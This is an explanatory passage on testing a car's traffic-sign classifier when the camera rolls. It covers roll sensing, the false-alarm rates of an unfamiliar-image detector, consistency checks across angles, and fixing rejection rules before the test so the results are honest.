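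The sensor has to be on the camera itself, because one elsewhere in the car won't detect a slipped mounting. The system also needs a gyroscope or a view of the horizon, because in a bend with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, an accelerometer alone would show a roll of about 11 degrees even if the camera were level. No sensor in the car measures how far a signpost is bent.

A detector of unfamiliar images could cover some of what the roll sensor misses. It might reject a sign whose features are too far from those of any training photograph. Suppose 1% of signs are unusual, and the detector rejects 90% of them and 2% of ordinary signs. Out of 10,000 signs, it would reject 90 of the 100 unusual ones and 198 ordinary ones, so about two thirds of its rejections would be false alarms. The other 10 unusual signs would still reach the classifier.

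Such a detector usually relies on learned features, so it may miss the same images that confuse the classifier, and it needs testing too. It also measures only whether an image is unusual, and a typical-looking sign can still change class when the camera rolls. The system could check for this more directly by classifying each sign at a few slightly different angles and rejecting it if the answers disagree. This takes several times the computation, and it misses cases where the answers all agree but would have been different with a level camera.

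Rejecting signs also makes a claim easier to meet, since a system that rejected every sign would never report a changed class. The team therefore has to fix the rejection rules before the test and report how many signs of each class the system rejected. Rare signs are the most likely to look unfamiliar, so a detector could keep their failure rate low by rejecting most of them.
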